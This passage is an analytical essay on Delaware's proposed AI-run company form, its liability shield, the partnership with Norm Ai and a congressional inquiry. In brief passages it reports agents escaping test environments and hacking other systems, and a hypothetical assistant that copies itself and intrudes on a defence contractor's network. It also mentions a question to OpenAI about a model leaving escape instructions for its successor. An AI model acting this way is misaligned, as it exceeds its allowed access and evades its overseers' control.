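Critics disagree about whether the shield is too weak or too strong. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the corporate law scholar Ann Lipton questioned whether an AIC would give its owner the intended protection. The top-up duty is a strong reason to share her doubt. Jenkins raised a more basic objection by asking why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

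Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, takes nearly the opposite view from Lipton. He told the *Financial Times* that the shield appeared too generous and lacked a developed justification, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The bar on agency and instrumentality claims supports his view. *Brave New World*, from The D&O Diary, a blog on insurance for directors and officers, describes the AIC's limited liability as the same kind a more traditional company offers. That is true of the basic rule but not of the additional protection.

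Both professors can find support in the bill because the member's protection depends largely on how a court would read the top-up duty. If the duty covers every loss, the member has less protection than the owner of an LLC, but if it covers only routine shortfalls, a well-funded member has more.

David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania worried about "outsourcing liability" and called the idea a solution in search of a problem, WHYY reported. Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the state was not trying to shield liability but "to define where exactly liability lands". Zeberkiewicz, speaking to Spotlight Delaware, compared the AIC to any LLC, which people form so that a business's owners "are not automatically liable" for its debts. Zeberkiewicz's description is more accurate. The draft does define where liability lands, but for an honest mistake by a well-funded AIC, the AIC is liable and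 the customer bears any shortfall unless the top-up duty covers it.

A business customer can protect itself to some extent, because it would know about the shield before signing and could ask the owner for a guarantee or decline the deal. Baker's objection is strongest for outsiders, such as people whose data the agent leaked, who would face the same shield without having agreed to anything.

Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia told WHYY that there is "no overarching regulatory plan" for the fallout from AI-governed companies. This slightly overstates the problem for the test itself, since participants must submit wind-down plans and the state can halt an agent. The criticism applies better to compensation. An AIC may buy insurance to protect itself or its member, but the draft does not require it to, and it creates no fund for people whose losses exceed the AIC's assets. A Bloomberg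 Law commentary cited by WHYY argued that the proposal needs more detail before it is tested. The most important missing detail is the minimum capital amount. A $10,000 requirement would be close to a formality, while few firms would apply if the minimum were $10 million.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez reply that a legal identity creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach", backed by capital. This helps most when a victim would otherwise not know whom to sue.

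### The case for companies that identify AI agents

Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, give a fuller defence of companies run by AI. They start with the difficulty of telling which AI did what. In their hypothetical case, set in 2030, a user lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later the FBI comes to the user's home because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the change.

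Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs "thin" identity, which ties each action of an AI to a human who may have to answer for it. They argue that it will also need "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the system that misbehaved. They propose the "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. Each A-corp has a secure digital certificate, and an act without it does not legally count as the company's. The managing AI can pass limited permissions to others. Because the A-corp holds the money and other resources that its AIs need, they have a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. The company should then respond to fines and lawsuits as a single actor would.

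The argument for thin identity is convincing, and the AIC would partly provide it by putting the owner's name on a public register. But A-corps must have identifiable human owners, whereas an AIC's registered owner can be an LLC whose own owners are not listed, so the register might name only another company.

The argument for thick identity is more speculative. It depends on the assumption that AI agents will protect a company's assets because they need those assets for their own goals, which may not hold for an agent that its owner can quickly retrain or replace. The AIC is also a poor test of the idea because the draft requires signed records but no secure certificate, and it does not make an unsigned act void.

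Arbel and colleagues also conclude that voluntary adoption will not be enough, and they discuss legal mandates. Delaware's draft contains no mandate, so an owner who disliked the capital test, the records or the public certificate could run the same agent through an ordinary LLC.

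## Reactions since the plan was announced in July 2026

The draft bill became public in June 2026. On July 14, Secretary of State Patibanda-Sanchez presented the plan to a national audience in a *Fortune* article written with John Nay, the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai. The company encodes laws and regulations into AI systems, according to WHYY. The article led to much more scrutiny of the plan, including an inquiry from Congress by October.

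### The argument in Fortune

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez begin by claiming that today's technology already makes autonomous commerce possible. That claim holds up. Quinn reported that Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by the agent Luna, opened to test how much of a retail business AI could run alone. Chandrasekaran told Spotlight Delaware that her team's agents produce about 10,000 pieces of code in a few minutes, work that might take her a couple of years. Neither example shows that many businesses run this way, or that they run well. Andon Market also counts slightly against the plan, because the people behind it could open it without a new kind of company.

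The paper then argues that a ban on such activity would probably fail. Whether it would depends on what the ban covers. A state can fairly easily stop an AI agent from holding a formal office, and Delaware already does so by requiring corporate directors to be natural persons. It would be much harder to stop a business from letting software make the decisions while a human signs the papers, because outsiders rarely see whether a person or the software chose a price or a supplier.

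They argue that the law should give agents a recognised identity because a ban would fail. They compare the AIC with the modern corporation, the series LLC (one LLC divided into compartments with separate assets) and the public benefit corporation, which pursues a stated public purpose alongside profit. All three met opposition and later became common, they write. But they chose only successful examples. Relatively few states copied the low-profit LLC that Vermont introduced in 2008, and North Carolina repealed its version within a few years. People also managed the companies in all three examples, so their success is weak evidence about a company that software manages.

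Their boldest prediction is that if the United States offers such businesses no accountable home, the commerce will move abroad and onto "anonymous infrastructure" that no court can reach. They give no example. Cryptocurrency is probably their best precedent, since some of the largest exchanges based themselves abroad while American rules were unclear. But American courts still reached them. In 2023 a New York jury convicted the founder of FTX, an exchange headquartered in the Bahamas.

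The prediction is also hard to reconcile with Nay's own 2023 essay. If several states' laws already leave room for a company with no human in charge, an honest business has little reason to leave the country. Someone who wants anonymity is unlikely to apply to a programme that requires a named owner, capital and audits. The sandbox might still attract firms that accept supervision and want more legal certainty than an ordinary LLC gives them, but nobody has shown how many such firms exist.

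Finally, they argue that a supervised test would give legislators evidence. That is reasonable, but the evidence would come from unusually careful firms. Under the Delaware General Assembly's draft, applicants would need capital, wind-down plans and a way to switch off the agent, and could deal only with other entities. Legislators would learn little from these firms' success about how poorly funded agents treat consumers. They would learn more if the firms failed, because less prepared firms without supervision would probably do worse.

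Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's underlying thesis is that "democratically determined law is the ultimate source of AI alignment". Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people want. They think legislatures and courts turn human goals into instructions that a machine can read. Law is one source of such instructions, but plenty of bad conduct is legal, and managing a company does not make an agent law-abiding. The thesis is also close to a description of Norm Ai's product.

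### What Norm Ai does in the project

Accounts of Norm Ai's role differ. In *Fortune*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that a partnership "led by Norm Ai" was developing the "framework for industry engagement with AICs", which could mean as little as recruiting companies and collecting their views. Norm Ai reprinted the article on its own website and introduced it as "announcing Norm Ai's partnership with the state of Delaware". *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*, published by the payments news site PYMNTS, describes the partnership as developing the whole initiative.

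The Innovation Attorney, a lawyer's newsletter, goes further and says the bill was "drafted alongside Norm Ai" after investors valued the company at $1.2 billion in June 2026. That timing looks wrong, since the public draft is time-stamped June 2. Spotlight Delaware's June report named Zeberkiewicz as principal drafter and did not mention Norm Ai. The company may have advised on the text, but the public evidence does not establish that.

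The Department of State declined to tell WHYY whether Delaware was paying Norm Ai or what written agreements existed between them. There may be no payments in either direction.

Even an unpaid partner would have a commercial interest here. If AICs became common, each would have to record its agent's actions, monitor its capital and stay within its stated purpose, and a firm that builds legal rules into software could sell help with all of that. Uncertainty about when an agent's orders bind its AIC could add to the demand. Suppose the packaging agent from the earlier example orders ten years' worth of film, and its owner tells the supplier that the agent had no authority to do so. The Innovation Attorney points out that the duties to hold capital, keep a log and warn counterparties do not determine whether that order binds the AIC. The newsletter argues that the contract would bind the company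 only if the agent's compliance system could prove that the agent had acted within its authority.

A court might well take the simpler approach of treating the agent like any other company manager, whose apparent authority outsiders can usually rely on. But if judges or the Sandbox Committee came to expect technical proof, every AIC would need software that could provide it.

Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, pointed out that the official who would run the programme and the founder of the firm building it had written the plan together. The draft's basic eligibility rules would not stop Norm Ai or its customers from applying through a Delaware entity. If either applied, the Secretary would be vetting an application from the state's own partner or that partner's clients.

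An innocent explanation for the partnership is that a department that registers companies may need outside help to understand AI agents. The article also invited other companies that build agents to help develop the framework, so the arrangement may not be exclusive. Delaware could clear up most of the doubt by publishing its agreement with Norm Ai or stating that none exists.

### Is there a problem to solve?

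Mark Cuban's post in April 2026 came closest to a public request for an AI-run company, and Governor Meyer replied "On it!" The post cannot have started the project, because Meyer had signed HJR 7 nine months earlier.

Three facts support David Hoffman's view that the idea is a solution in search of a problem. No large company or lobbying group is known to have asked for it, the subcommittee members admitted they could not foresee which rules applicants would want waived, and owners can already let an agent run an ordinary LLC.

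Lawrence Cunningham, who directs the University of Delaware's John L. Weinberg Center for Corporate Governance, disagrees. He told WHYY that Delaware "would be irresponsible to ignore this" because it is the leading state both for forming LLCs and for incorporating larger companies. That is a good reason for Delaware to study the subject, but a weaker one for passing this particular bill, because the state could also commission research, clarify how its LLC law applies to agents, or test agents inside ordinary companies without an additional liability shield.

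Agents cause real problems. WHYY's headline in September mentioned "reports of agents going rogue", and TechSpot referred in October to agents that had hacked other companies. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In those cases the companies responsible identified themselves. Their difficulty was controlling the agents, and a new legal entity would have done little to help. The AIC better addresses harm from an agent whose owner is hard to find, if such an owner would register an AIC.

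Delaware also has a financial reason to act. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission in June that the state would collect fees from people forming AICs, as it does for LLCs. The direct gain might be modest. If each AIC paid $300 a year, the flat tax Delaware has long charged LLCs, 100,000 AICs would bring in $30 million, about 1.5% of the roughly $2 billion that companies pay now.

The threat of losing existing business is probably a larger concern. Spotlight Delaware noted that the proposal came while the state was trying to remain the leading legal home for companies despite attacks from Elon Musk and others. Musk moved Tesla's legal home to Texas in 2024 after a Court of Chancery judge voided his pay package. If AI-run companies became common and another state offered them clearer rules first, Delaware could lose far more than the AIC fees. That is a sensible motive for a state government,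 but it better explains why Delaware would want to be early than why the public needs the AIC.

Few other interested groups have commented. No major AI developer appears to have taken a public position on the bill, though some technology executives like the general idea. TechSpot noted that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in November 2025 that he wanted his company to be the first big firm run by an AI. An AIC may have only one owner, so OpenAI could not become one, but it could own one through a Delaware company.

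Insurers, consumer groups and AI safety researchers also seem to have published little about the plan. Consumer groups may see less urgency because AICs could not deal with individuals during the test. The lack of comment from insurers matters more, because their prices would give an outside estimate of how risky AICs are. Lawyers have written much of the commentary, and it has often been sceptical. Jenkins, writing for corporate law practitioners a week before the *Fortune* article, thought people might look back on the proposal as the moment the AI craze "jumped the shark", or passed its peak and became absurd.

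### The congressional inquiry

On October 26, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, wrote to Meyer to request documents about the AIC. The headline of his press release, reprinted by Targeted News Service, lists two concerns, "Potential for Harm" and "Lack of Transparency". According to TechSpot, Comer asked for details of safety assessments and industry involvement. He argued that putting an AI in charge could protect owners and investors from liability for harmful actions, and warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives.

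Comer has a good case on transparency. The Department of State had refused a month earlier to describe its dealings with Norm Ai, and the draft would exempt participants' filings from public records requests. His request for safety assessments may produce less, because no AIC exists yet and the draft has each applicant describe the risks of its own innovation. Still, if Delaware has not assessed the programme as a whole, that would be worth knowing before lawmakers vote. The complaint about liability is partly right, since the draft makes owners liable for fraud and willful lawbreaking, but the AIC alone may be liable for an honest mistake.

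The warning about federal legislation is somewhat less significant than it sounds. The Supreme Court requires congressional investigations to serve a legislative purpose, so letters like this one routinely mention possible laws. Congress could still override Delaware, although states have traditionally written most American company law.

Party politics may have played a part. Meyer is a Democrat, and Comer sent the letter eight days before the midterm elections. In Delaware, however, work on the sandbox has had Republican support from the start.

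Meyer's office told the technology site Ars Technica that it was reviewing the letter, TechSpot reported on October 28. Neither the governor nor the committee appears to have published a fuller reply or any of the documents since.

Democrats won the House in November and will take control in January 2027, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Comer will then lose the chair and the power to issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence. His letter was only a request, and if Delaware has not complied by then, the new chair can renew it, issue a subpoena or drop it.

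Democrats have so far concentrated on the companies that build AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that House Democrats had asked OpenAI, among other things, whether one of its models had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. They also wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, which only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could arrange at the time. In *Brown in AI Hearing* (2026), a December 2 press release, Representative Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, called for stronger federal oversight of AI, better cybersecurity and more protection for workers. Brown is the vice ranking member of the Oversight subcommittee that deals with information technology.

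Comer's inquiry will probably fade, since a Democratic chair has other priorities and less reason to embarrass a Democratic governor. The risk of federal interference may remain, however. A national law to strengthen oversight of AI agents could restrict Delaware's sandbox even if Congress never had the AIC in mind.

### The bill in December 2026

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have introduced the bill. Quinn's November article still linked to the June 2 text, and no later version seems to be public. The *Fortune* article differs from that text in places. For instance, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction", but one clause of the draft allows only the AIC's owner to sue over the AIC's rights. This could mean that revisions are under way, or that they summarised the draft loosely.

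The draft's heading refers to the 153rd General Assembly, whose term ended with the November elections. The 154th convenes on January 12, 2027, and its regular session runs until June 30. A member would have to sponsor the bill and introduce it under a new heading. WHYY reported in September that lawmakers were expected to consider the draft when they returned in January.

The bill needs the votes of three-fifths of all members in each chamber (25 of 41 representatives and 13 of 21 senators), so an absence has the same effect as a vote against it. It would fail if 17 representatives or nine senators opposed it or were absent. Democrats held 27 House seats and 15 Senate seats after the 2024 elections. With similar numbers, they could pass it alone if they lost no more than two of their own votes in each chamber.
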